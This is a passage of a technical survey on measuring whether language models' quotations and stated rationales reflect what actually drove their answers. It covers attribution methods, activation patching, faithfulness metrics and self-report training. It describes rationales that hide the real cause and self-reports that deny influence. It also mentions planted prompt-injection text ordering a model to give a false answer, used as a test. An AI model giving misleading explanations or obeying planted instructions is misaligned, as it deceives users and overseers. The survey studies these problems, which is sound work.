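An evaluator who computes attribution scores for the whole response will conclude that Model B relied mainly on the chest pain and the left arm. Almost all of the score for those details comes from copying. A model is very unlikely to reproduce nine exact words that it hasn't seen, so a quotation will nearly always have a high attribution to its own source, whatever the answer depended on.

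Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, let the user choose any stretch of a response as the target and score it using its probability given the question, the context and the response so far. They distinguish this kind of attribution from a search for supporting text. If a model misreads a sentence and writes a false claim, no passage supports it, but the attribution should still point to the misread sentence.

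When the rationale comes before the answer, holding the response so far fixed means the model can still read the quotations in the rationale after the evaluator deletes them from the note. The score for "urgent" therefore misses any influence that passed through the rationale. To include that influence, the evaluator has to let the model write a new rationale after each deletion.

### Removing one source at a time

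The simplest attribution method repeats the removal test for every sentence or passage. Its score for source s is:

leave-one-out score = ln P(response | question, context) − ln P(response | question, context without s)

A context with 98 sentences needs 99 runs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) presents several ways to reduce this computation. When two versions of the context begin with the same text, the program can reuse its stored calculations for that text, which about halves the computation without changing the scores.

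The other shortcuts are approximations. A program can first measure the effect of removing whole paragraphs, then test sentences one by one only in the paragraphs with the largest effects. It can also calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family, or use the smaller model to discard unimportant passages before the large one scores the rest. Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster. Scoring the context then took about one thirtieth of the time the model needed to write the response.

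Liu and colleagues tested the assumption behind the paragraph shortcut on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents. The effect of removing a paragraph correlated closely (0.97) with the sum of the effects of removing its sentences. The assumption fails for Model A, whose two phrases have separate effects of 0.02 and 0.03 but a joint effect of 0.57, because either phrase is enough. The program would keep the right paragraph but then rate nothing in it as important.

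Using a small stand-in model can also hide the difference an evaluator is looking for. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the scores of models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model, which makes small models useful for finding the relevant passage in a long document. But an evaluator who wants to compare Model A with Model B can't use A as a stand-in for B, because the scores would describe only A.

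### Removing random combinations

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes several sources at once and estimates each one's effect from the pattern of results:

1. Split the context into sources, usually sentences, and choose the part of the response to explain.
2. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each with a probability of one half.
3. Run the model on that subset and record the probability p of the original text.
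4. Repeat this, for example 32 times, and convert each probability to a logit, ln[p/(1 − p)], which has no upper or lower limit.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the logit from the sources that were present.

The fitted model has the form:

predicted logit = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

Here, v is 1 if a source was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight w is the source's attribution score. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. For the same reason, 32 runs were enough for an example with 98 sentences about Antarctica, fewer than leave-one-out would need.

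Random combinations help with redundant evidence because some runs leave out both copies. For Model A's two phrases, we can work out the averages from the four probabilities in the removal test:

| Phrase | Effect when the other phrase is present | Effect when the other phrase is absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "chest pain since Tuesday" | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 | 0.89 − 0.35 = 0.54 | 0.28 |
| "spreads to the left arm" | 0.92 − 0.89 = 0.03 | 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55 | 0.29 |

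Leave-one-out gives the two phrases scores of 0.02 and 0.03, while averaging gives them 0.28 and 0.29. The averages add up to 0.57, the full effect of removing both phrases. ContextCite works with logits, so without the penalty its weights would be 1.48 and 1.58, but they lead to the same conclusion that both phrases mattered about equally.

Comparing the averages with leave-one-out scores shows whether the phrases can replace each other. The averages alone don't show this, because they would be the same for a model in which the first phrase always adds 0.28 and the second always adds 0.29. Leave-one-out would also give 0.28 and 0.29 for that model. A source with a high average and a low leave-one-out score probably has a substitute elsewhere in the context.

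A linear model also can't accurately represent a case where either phrase is enough. Fitted to Model A's four logits, it predicts a probability of 0.50 when both phrases are missing, but the true figure is 0.35. The problem grows with the number of copies. If a fact appears four times, like the one about mudslinging that Yuan and colleagues found in a long report, a copy makes a difference only when the other three are missing. That happens in one run out of eight, so each copy's weight is an eighth of the joint effect, and the four weights add up to only half of it. With so few informative runs, the penalty could reduce some of those weights to zero.

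Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluated ContextCite on summaries and on questions about Wikipedia text, using Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. They removed the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the probability of the response fell. They also checked whether the scores could rank new random removals by their effect. With 32 runs, ContextCite consistently matched or beat the alternatives, including attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. These tests show that ContextCite predicts the effects of removal well, as a measure of reliance must.

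Another experiment tested ContextCite on answers with a known cause. The researchers put hidden instructions into the context, such as an order to ignore everything else and give a false answer. When such an attack changed the response, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is good evidence that the method finds a single strong cause, but weaker evidence that it works on an ordinary document, where several sentences and the model's memory may each support the same answer.

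### Attention weights and gradients

Repeated removal is slow, while a single run already produces numbers that seem to show what the model is looking at. Language models contain many attention heads. When a head processes a token, it gives that token and each earlier one a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and then adds up vectors computed from those tokens:

head output = λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + … + λₙvₙ

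The weight λ measures how much of a token's vector v the head takes in, but not what the vector contains or what later parts of the model do with it. Suppose a head gives "Tuesday" a weight of 0.6 and "arm" a weight of 0.1, but the "Tuesday" vector pushes the model towards "urgent" by 0.01 and the "arm" vector pushes it by 0.5. Their contributions are 0.006 and 0.05, so "arm" matters more despite receiving less attention.

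Attention scores can also mislead about where information came from. After a few layers, the vector at "arm" can contain information from any word before it, including the age, so a head in Model B that attends to "arm" may be collecting the number 78. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a method called attention flow that follows these transfers through the layers. Its scores agree with removal effects better than raw attention weights do, but even good attention scores may not identify the explanation.

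A gradient measures how fast the answer's probability changes when someone slightly adjusts the numbers that represent a word. It describes the effect of a very small change, whereas deleting a word is a large one. In Model A's full note, a slight change to "chest pain" would probably have almost no effect, since the other phrase is enough to keep the answer the same. The gradient could be close to zero for both phrases even though removing both would lower the probability by 0.57. A large gradient can also mislead, because the small adjustment may not correspond to any real change of wording.

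Combining the two kinds of score fixes some of these problems. Grad-ELLM, from *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), uses attention to weight the tokens and gradients to weight the components of their vectors. That would correct the "Tuesday" example, but not the saturation in Model A. MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues developed in 2024 for answers based on retrieved documents, compares the model's predictions with and without the context and uses gradients to trace an answer to its sources. The comparison helps show whether the answer was sensitive to the context at all, but the gradients still only estimate which document was responsible.

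How well attention predicts the effect of removing text depends on the model. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' comparison, attention scores did nearly as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. An evaluator would have to run removals on a new model to find out whether its attention scores predict their effects.

### Attention as a way to choose citations

In *Citation Failure*, Buchmann and Gurevych (2025) tested whether citations chosen using a model's attention are better than the ones the model writes itself. They scored each document in each attention head and took a weighted average across heads. ICR gives every head the same weight. QR uses only the 16 or 32 heads that best picked out relevant documents in training examples. AT2 learns its weights from the effects of removing text, so that a document's attention score predicts how much the response would change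 without it. AT2 is therefore the most likely of the three to measure reliance, whereas QR's heads are chosen for finding relevant text.

On two new kinds of task, questions about scientific articles and summaries of government reports, QR beat the models' own citations by at least 5 percentage points for all six models tested. On the main benchmark, however, Qwen3-8B's and Qwen3-32B's own citations beat QR. All the attention methods worked better when the answer appeared word for word in the document, and worse when the answer was just "yes" or "no". They also worked better when the calculation excluded the models' written reasoning. Perhaps the models were taking facts from their own reasoning instead of going back to the documents.

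These results measure whether the cited documents support the answer, because Buchmann and Gurevych counted a citation as correct if it pointed to a document needed to verify the answer, even if the model could have stated the fact without that document. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A complete citation must include both the document that names Kinshasa as the capital and the one that reports a coup there on 28 March 2004.

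Models often did not cite the documents needed for earlier steps, such as the one that names the capital. On one set of questions like this, even GPT-5.2 cited only 87.0% of the required documents for the questions it answered correctly. When a single document contained the answer word for word, GPT-5.2 cited the right document every time.

If the model learned from the uncited first document that Kinshasa is the capital, its answer relied on a text that shares no words with the date. If it already knew the capital, citing only the second document gives an incomplete proof but may accurately show what the answer depended on. A removal test with a false capital in the first document would help to distinguish these cases.

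### Copying internal values between runs

Activation patching changes the model's calculations and leaves the text alone. An activation is one of the internal values that a model computes while it processes text. The researcher runs the model on two similar inputs that lead to different outputs, copies the activation at one position and layer from one run into the other, and measures how far the output moves:

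patching score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

"Clean" and "corrupted" are the outputs of the two original runs. A score of 0 means the copied value didn't change the corrupted output, and a score of 1 means it completely restored the clean output. If the clean output is 4, the corrupted output is −2 and the patched output is 1, the score is 3/6, or 0.5.

Van Dort and Heuss used this method to study Llama-3.1-8B's citations and traced the effect of matching names to a single word in the question. The question "What is the capital of Uganda?" was the same in both runs, but the activation at "Uganda" depended on whether the document also mentioned that country. Copying this activation from one run to the other was enough to restore or break the citation.

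The effect of copying also depended on its direction. Putting one attention head's corrupted value into a clean run removed more than 60% of the citation behavior, while putting one head's clean value into a corrupted run usually restored only 10% to 30%. This would be expected if the model cites only when several conditions all hold, since breaking one could then disrupt citation but restoring one would not be enough.

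There is also some evidence against the study's suggestion that citing runs in parallel with answering. Strengthening the citation components hardly affected the answers to simple questions, but on HotpotQA it raised the share of correct answers from 0.55 to 0.64, so there the components affected more than citing. The same change raised the share of fully correct citations from 0.1% to only 2.4%. Testing whether the components for citing and answering overlap would require mapping the ones that produce the answer, which van Dort and Heuss did not do.

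### Comparing the causes of the answer and the explanation

In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025) replaced a few important words in a question so that the correct answer changed, then patched the activations at each later position and layer in turn. This produced one map of the activations that affected the answer and another of those that affected the explanation. Their score, Causal Faithfulness, is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if the maps have the same pattern.

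Model B should get a low score on such a test, because its answer depends on the age while its explanation depends on the words it copies. But an explanation can be false even when the two maps are similar. If Model B wrote "I ignored the patient's age of 78", both its answer and its explanation would depend on the age, but the explanation would be false.

Among six Gemma-2 models, those with instruction training generally scored higher than the versions without it. For example, on a task about statements that contradict common sense, the 27-billion-parameter model scored 0.51 with this training and 0.39 without it. Each task was scored on 100 questions.

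A similar measure, CC-SHAP, compares the causes of answers and explanations using SHAP, which averages the effects of removing words in many combinations. CC-SHAP and Causal Faithfulness can rank models in opposite orders. On commonsense questions, the smallest instruction-trained Gemma model scored 0.74 on CC-SHAP and the largest scored 0.15, while on Causal Faithfulness the smallest scored 0.25 and the largest 0.37.

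Yeo and colleagues argue that SHAP is less reliable than patching because it feeds the model unnatural fragments of text. When they changed the words that determined an answer, patching scored those words above the rest in nearly 95% of cases, while SHAP often didn't. But this comparison favors patching because the replaced words are the only difference between the two runs, so patching is most likely to find an effect in the activations at those words.

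### Asking a model where its answer came from

A user can also ask the model whether an answer came from the document or from memory. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the reply. They gave four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" The document might state that the capital is Paris, state that it is Tokyo, give the capital of Canada, or mention snow on the hills. After the model answered, they asked it to name its source in one word, "context" or "knowledge".

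For every token a model processes, it stores two vectors, a key and a value, which it can use when processing later tokens. The researchers changed these vectors after the model answered but before asking it about the answer's source. The visible question and answer stayed the same.

| Change to the stored vectors | Reports of the source that changed, in all four models |
|---|---|
| Delete the document that said "Tokyo" | 0% |
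| Replace that document with an irrelevant one | 0% |
| Replace an irrelevant document with one that states the model's answer | 0% |
| Replace the stored question and answer with those from a run with a different kind of document | 100% |

The last row uses pairs of runs in which the model gave the same answer, "Paris". In one run it had a supporting document and reported "context", and in the other it had an irrelevant document and reported "knowledge". Copying the stored question and answer from one run into the other always changed the report to match the run they came from, although the document stayed the same. Copying between runs with the same kind of document never changed the report.

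The models' reports therefore depended on information left over from processing the question and writing the answer, not on comparing the answer with the document again. The models could have made that comparison, because they could quote the new document in every run where the researchers had replaced the old one. Using leftover information is better than guessing afterwards, but Afendulev and colleagues leave open what that information represents. It might record that the answer used the document, or merely that a relevant document was available.

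They then calculated the average difference between the stored values in runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, and added or subtracted a multiple of it. Using three times the average difference reversed 98.9% to 100% of the reports in the two smaller models, while random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%. A weaker version, applied while the model was answering, also changed the answers. When the document said "Tokyo" and the model was told to follow it, the change switched 71% of OLMo-3-7B's answers and 51% of Qwen3-8B's to the remembered fact.

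This suggests some connection between the stored information and the source the model uses. The connection is incomplete, because a change that reverses nearly all the reports may not reverse nearly all the answers. The researchers also kept only runs in which both the answer and the report were as expected, so the study can't show how often such reports are accurate. Even the expected report of "context" may be wrong when the answer "Paris" is both in the document and in what the model learned during training.

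Matching words do not prove that a model copied them from the stored text. In a side result, the researchers deleted the stored document and then asked Qwen3-32B to repeat it. In 26.2% of cases, the model reconstructed it from its own answer. The sentences were short and predictable, so this was much easier than reconstructing a triage note would be.

### Quoted words compared with human and causal evidence

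*Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) compared the words that models quoted with the words people had marked as important, and examined the effects of masking the quotations. The study tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, checking facts, and detecting hate speech. Each model gave a label, copied one to three pieces of the input as evidence, and wrote an explanation. For inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, the researchers asked for the explanation either in the same language or in English, but the quotations always stayed in the original language.

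Asking for English changed which words the models quoted. The table shows Qwen's results for Hindi sentence pairs. Here, comprehensiveness is the share of labels that changed when the researchers masked the quoted words, and sufficiency is the share that stayed the same when they masked everything else. Higher is better for both.

| Measure | Explanation in Hindi | Explanation in English |
|---|---|---|
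| Correct labels | 81.1% | 80.6% |
| Overlap with words people marked (F1) | 0.417 | 0.467 |
| Comprehensiveness | 71.9% | 46.1% |
| Sufficiency | 25.3% | 38.7% |

When the explanation was in English, comprehensiveness, which measures how much the label depends on the quoted text, fell in all 24 combinations of language, task and model. Overlap with the text that people chose rose in 16 of them. A quotation can therefore look better to a person while the label depends on it less. The models also wrote the label before the quotations, so the quotations could not have caused it.

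In one example, a woman takes an umbrella because it is raining, and Qwen has to label whether she used the umbrella because of the rain. When Qwen explains its answer in Hindi, it quotes both the rain and the umbrella, and masking both changes its label. When it explains in English, it quotes only the rain, and masking that leaves the label unchanged. Banerjee and colleagues call this pattern deceptive.

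Falling comprehensiveness and rising sufficiency are weaker evidence of post-hoc rationalization than the study suggests, because overdetermination produces the same combination. If the quoted words and the rest of the input are each enough to produce the label, masking the quotation changes nothing and keeping only the quotation preserves the label. The study also has no control that masks the same amount of randomly chosen text. Its best-supported conclusion is that changing the language of the explanation can change how much a label depends on the quoted words, with almost no change in accuracy.

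The study did not compare the quotations with attention, gradient or ContextCite scores. Making this comparison would mean scoring every word for its effect on the label, then checking whether the quoted words rank above unquoted words of similar length and position. Scoring the words for their effect on the explanation instead would mostly measure copying.

*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) makes a related comparison for models that decide whether two records describe the same thing. The models rated the importance of each feature, such as a name or a price, and separately proposed changes that would reverse their decision. The features they rated highly often differed from the ones they proposed changing. Agreement was lowest for Llama-3.1, low for ChatGPT-5, and higher for Claude-4.6. Both lists came from the models' own explanations, so even perfect agreement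 would not show that either list was right. The lists can also differ when both are right, because changing one important feature may not be enough to reverse a decision.

### Testing the measures on edited models

All these measures would be easier to judge if researchers knew the right answer in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tried to arrange this by editing what models believe. Suppose one version of a model believes that Berlin is the capital of France and another believes that it is London. Asked whether Paris is the capital, both answer "no". The explanation "because Berlin is the capital" is faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. A good measure should give the faithful explanation the higher score:

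diagnosticity = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) / (all pairs)

They tested seven measures and mostly made the edits by putting the false facts in the prompt. The table shows results for two of the four tasks. The first number in each cell is for Qwen2.5-7B and the second is for Gemma-2-9B.

| Measure | Checking facts | Counting objects |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering (cut the explanation short) | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.468 / 0.286 |
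| Filler (replace the explanation with dots) | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.432 / 0.266 |
| Paraphrasing the explanation | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.609 / 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP, with the explanation before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.539 / 0.506 |
| Inserting a word into the question | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |

Zaman and Srivastava compare these scores with 0.5, the score expected from choosing at random. No measure beat chance by a statistically significant margin for every task and model. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring slightly above 0.5 in all eight cases and significantly above it in five. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no measure did significantly better than chance. The most worrying result came from the filler test, which, on the same task, usually ranked the right explanation higher for Qwen and the wrong one higher for Gemma. Good results on one model therefore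 may not carry over to another.

The zeros look worse than they are because word insertion gives each explanation only a pass or a fail, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A measure that passes both explanations every time therefore scores zero. Such a measure is useless for choosing between explanations, but it never prefers the wrong one. When the researchers replaced a pass-or-fail version of the filler test with one that used probabilities, its score for Qwen on the fact-checking task rose from 0.008 to 0.824, and much of that increase must come from breaking ties.

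The results also depend on whether the edits worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether the supposedly faithful explanation was more predictable to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on the analogy task, where the edits may not have replaced what the models had originally learned about famous capitals. This makes CC-SHAP's high scores for Gemma on the analogy task, 0.898 and 0.939, hard to interpret.

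The explanations in this benchmark state facts from the edits rather than quoting a patient note, but the same design would work for quotations. A researcher could train one triage model to sort patients by age and another to sort them by symptoms, then score two rationales for "urgent" against each model, one quoting "aged 78" and the other quoting "spreads to the left arm". A useful measure would score the age rationale higher for the first model and the symptom rationale higher for the second. String matching would score both rationales at 100 for both models, since both quotations are exact.

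## Ways to make a quotation track what the model relied on

The tests so far check whether a finished model's answer depended on the text it quoted. Developers can also try to build that dependence into the system. The most direct way is the two-step design from Jacovi and Goldberg's film-review example, where the answering step receives only the text that the first step selected. If the first step selects "chest pain since Tuesday" and "spreads to the left arm" from the triage note, the answering step can't use the patient's age, which wasn't selected.

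### Answering from the selection alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, proposed this design for text classifiers. A generator keeps or drops each word, and an encoder makes a prediction from the words that remain. The two learn together to minimize a cost:

cost = prediction error + λ₁ · (words kept) + λ₂ · (switches between kept and dropped words)

The second term favors short selections and the third favors whole phrases. The generator learns which words to keep without labeled examples. On beer reviews, it learned to pick phrases such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" to predict the appearance rating. Of the words it kept for that rating, 96.3% came from sentences that people had labeled as describing the beer's appearance.

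Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, used separately trained models. One model learns the task from the full text, and its attention weights or gradients determine which words to keep. A new classifier then learns and predicts from those words alone. The table shows how much accuracy fell as a result, measured by macro F1, which gives each category equal weight and has a maximum of 1.

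| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Best version with selected text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Results of clinical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 |

The loss was largest for single sentences, where 20% of the text is only three or four words.

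The selection is sufficient for the answering step by construction, so the sufficiency score is exactly zero. The design also removes the redundant route that Shin and Kim's clinical model probably used, because no summary of the record reaches the answering step. But that step may still depend on only one of the selected words.

### A selector that has already decided

*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) says the design ensures that the selected words were responsible for the classification. This is true of the classifier but not always of the two steps together, as the film-review example shows.

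Suppose the selecting step works like Model B. It reads the whole note and, because the patient is 78, sends the answering step only the text about the chest pain and the left arm. For a 38-year-old with the same symptoms, it sends only "No fever. Came by taxi". The answering step uses only the text it receives, so it answers "urgent" for the first patient and "not urgent" for the second. The patient's age decides the outcome, even though every quotation is exact and every answer follows from its quotation.

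The selected text doesn't even need to be relevant. In an example from *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021), the selector classifies a review, then passes on its first word if the review is positive or its first two words if it is negative, so the classifier only has to count the words. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) reports signs of a similar code in Lei and colleagues' system when its selections had to be very short. Most comments on a beer's appearance begin with its color, so the selector could use some colors to signal a good rating and others to signal a bad one.

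*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several remedies. One adds another model that tries to predict the answer from the text the selector left out, and penalizes the selector during training if that model succeeds. In the triage example, the selector would then be penalized for leaving out the age. But as *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* points out, a selector could pass on all the relevant text along with its code, and the classifier could use only the code.

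Separate training, as in Jain and colleagues' system, removes the incentive to develop a code but not the influence of unselected text, because the importance scores come from a model that read everything. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their approach can't readily explain why the system chose a particular passage. An evaluator can look for such influences by changing the patient's age and checking whether the selection changes.

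### The same design with language models

Another problem is that a language model in the answering step may already know the answer. Asked for the capital of Germany, it can answer "Berlin" from almost any selection, just as Chen and colleagues' medical model answered many exam questions without any passages. Running the answering step with an empty selection would show how often the model can answer without the evidence.

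Some systems also leave the rest of the document in the prompt. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, had Google's Gemini model select passages, group them into a plan with one group per sentence, and write each sentence from its group. The selected passages serve as the citations. But in the later steps, the prompt only highlights these passages and still includes the source text around them, so the model can use text it didn't select.

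It seems to have done so. Annotators judged 109 sentences not fully supported by their highlights. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as a highlight or the one next to it. For long answers to questions, 94.4% of sentences had full support, compared with 87.6% for a method that cites whole documents. For summaries, the whole-document method did better, with 89.3% compared with 79.9%. The short citations cut the time needed to check each answer from 59 to 35 seconds.

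*MegaMem* (2026), a system for searching very large collections of text, enforces the restriction more strictly. Its answering model receives only a limited set of retrieved passages. Once the answer is fixed, another module picks the documents that support it, which reduces the average number of reported sources from 5.00 to 2.31. The restriction therefore applies to everything the answering model saw, but the shorter list shown to users reflects only the second module's assessment of which documents support the answer.

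In EVIGEN, the clinical system described earlier, a predictor's attribution scores determine which passages the language model sees. Li and colleagues found that this raised the joint pass rate on two of their checks by 3.4 to 11.6 percentage points compared with choosing passages by their similarity to a search query.

### Training a model to name what it relied on

Another approach lets the model use everything but trains it to report what it relied on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) call their version CREDIT. In the main test, a user asks a factual question and suggests an answer, which may be right or wrong. The model answers and adds a line that begins "RELIED ON:" and gives either a source or "none".

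To find out what that line should say, the researchers ask the model the same question four more times without the suggestion. They count how many of the four answers match the suggested one, and call this number c:

| Answer given with the suggestion | c | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the suggestion | 0 or 1 | influential |
| Matches the suggestion | 2 | left out |
| Matches the suggestion | 3 or 4 | not influential |
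| Differs from the suggestion | any | not influential |

They score the reports by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited)

A model that always credits the user scores 0.50, as does one that never does or one that guesses.

Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on 1,708 questions. The table shows six of them.

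| Model | Influential suggestions credited | Non-influential suggestions credited | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Most of the models nearly always wrote "none", while GPT-5 mini usually credited the user whether or not the suggestion had influenced its answer. The models seldom followed a wrong suggestion, so the figures for influential suggestions come from 126 to 396 cases per model. Performance also depended on the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of influential user suggestions but 92% of influential answer keys in its system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model).

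CREDIT turns the same measurement into training data. The researchers take a model's own responses, leave the reasoning and the answer alone, and rewrite only the last line to match the measured influence. They then train the model on the corrected responses, which cover user suggestions, retrieved passages, search results and another AI's answers. They trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters:

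| Model | Before, 105 questions | After, 105 questions | After, 1,708 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The last column is the one to compare with the frontier models because it uses the same questions. The trained models still did clearly better, but the frontier models were given only an instruction, so the comparison doesn't show that they couldn't learn the skill.

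### Why agreement is a poor sign of dependence

A user could skip the training and assume that the model relied on a suggestion whenever its answer matches. For wrong suggestions, this rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99, because a model rarely gives that particular wrong answer by itself. For correct suggestions, it scored only 0.53 to 0.58 with the two Qwen models. For example, when a user correctly suggested that Monopoly has 32 houses, Qwen3-8B said 32, but it had also said 32 in all four runs without the suggestion.

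On answers that match the suggestion, the matching rule credits the suggestion every time and scores exactly 0.50. The three main models trained with CREDIT scored 0.69 to 0.82 on these answers, so their reports contain information that the match does not. Over all answers to the 1,708 questions, however, the matching rule beat CREDIT for both DeepSeek models, 0.87 to 0.80 and 0.82 to 0.79.

A quotation that supports an answer also shows only that the source and the answer match, so it has the same weakness. It is least informative when the document is right and the model could have answered correctly without it, which is probably the usual case for a good model with good documents. The trained models also mistake agreement for reliance. In 139 of the 142 cases where Qwen3-8B wrongly credited a source, the answer agreed with that source.

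### An admission that stays in the reasoning

Zhou and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to mention the influence in its reasoning. They used the same kind of labels but inserted a sentence into the reasoning saying that the suggestion was shaping the answer. Balanced accuracy then reached 0.74 for the reasoning but stayed at 0.50 for the final line.

The training text may have been a cause, since 59% of the examples with an influential suggestion still ended in "none". So the researchers repeated the training without letting the model learn from the final line. The reasoning scored 0.73 and the final line 0.50 again, where the model credited none of the 52 influential suggestions. The model had probably learned to write a certain sentence at a certain place, with nothing in the training to connect that sentence to the final line.

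After CREDIT training, the final line contradicted a draft in the reasoning in 26% of the responses that contained a draft, compared with 2% before. In one case, a tag in the prompt falsely identified Fidel Castro as the leader Ramón Mercader assassinated. Qwen3-8B had answered "Leon Trotsky" all four times without the tag. With it, the model answered "Fidel Castro" and named the tag in its reasoning, but its final line read "none".

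### How far the reports can be trusted

Training on several kinds of source improved reports about some kinds that weren't in the training. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on long passages that the researchers hadn't written, which argued for false answers to science questions. Its score barely changed for notes in the system prompt, from 0.62 to 0.63. Training on user suggestions alone lowered the score for reports about search results from 0.72 to 0.53, because the model had learned to credit either the user or nothing.

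An accurate report of "none" means only that the model would usually have given the same answer without the source. The source may still have contributed, as either of Model A's two phrases might have. The labels also cover whole pieces of information, so a triage model trained on them might write only "RELIED ON: the note". Training it to name the age or the left arm would require labels made by deleting each phrase separately.

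Rerunning the model without the suggestion is a better option than CREDIT for anyone who can do it. A single answer from such a rerun reproduced the labels with a balanced accuracy of about 0.97, although this figure is optimistic because that answer was one of the four used to determine each label. CREDIT is more useful to someone who receives one response and can't edit the prompt.

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the result of a removal test directly. They added hints such as "Hint: B" to multiple-choice questions and recorded how Qwen3-8B answered with and without them. A second model, the explainer, then predicted whether removing the hint would change the answer and, if so, what the new answer would be. An explainer that started as a copy of Qwen3-8B got both parts right 83.4% of the time. The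 figure was 58.1% for one that started as Llama-3.1-8B and 8.9% for Qwen3-8B without this training.

Li, Guo and colleagues interpret the gap between the two trained explainers as evidence that a model has privileged access to its own workings, but shared knowledge could explain the gap more simply. The copy of Qwen3-8B has the same knowledge as the original, so it could work out the answer without the hint and compare it with the hinted answer, without observing any internal process. The prediction would be valuable to a user under either explanation. But the explainer is a separate trained copy answering a separate question, whereas CREDIT puts the report in the response that the user reads.

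### Explanations that help predict other answers

An explanation can also be useful without naming every cause correctly, if it helps people predict what the model will do next. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measures this. A predictor, which is another language model, sees one case and the answer it received, then predicts the answer to a similar case. It does this once with the explanation and once without it:

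normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33%, because it removes a third of the errors.

The study used five predictors to test 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The cases in each pair differed in at most two features, and all except the moral dilemmas came from real records. Each model's explanations helped the predictors, with gains ranging from 11.0% to 36.5% across models. By topic, the average gain ranged from 6.0% for moral dilemmas to 42.8% for diabetes.

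Most of this benefit seems to come from having any sensible explanation of the answer, rather than from a model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the gain for the GPT-5 family fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%. The gain fell in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 points, so models' own explanations do contain something extra.

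A rationale can also have a high gain while naming the wrong cause. Suppose Model B sorts 100 further patients by age alone, marking the old ones "urgent." Sixty are old and have chest pain, 30 are young and don't, five are young with chest pain, and five are old without it. A doctor who believes Model B's rationale expects "urgent" for everyone with chest pain and is right about 90 patients. A doctor who hasn't read it and guesses "urgent" every time is right about 65. The normalized gain is 0.25/0.35, or 71%, although the rationale never mentions age. The rationale helps the first doctor because chest pain and old age usually go together in these patients. That doctor is wrong only about the ten who have one without the other.

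In the study, the explanation left all five predictors wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, including 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of these errors may be due to chance variation in the models' answers. The paper describes its score as an average-case measure that may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee. A doctor reading a single rationale cannot tell from the score whether that rationale is misleading.

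### Removing what the explanation leaves out

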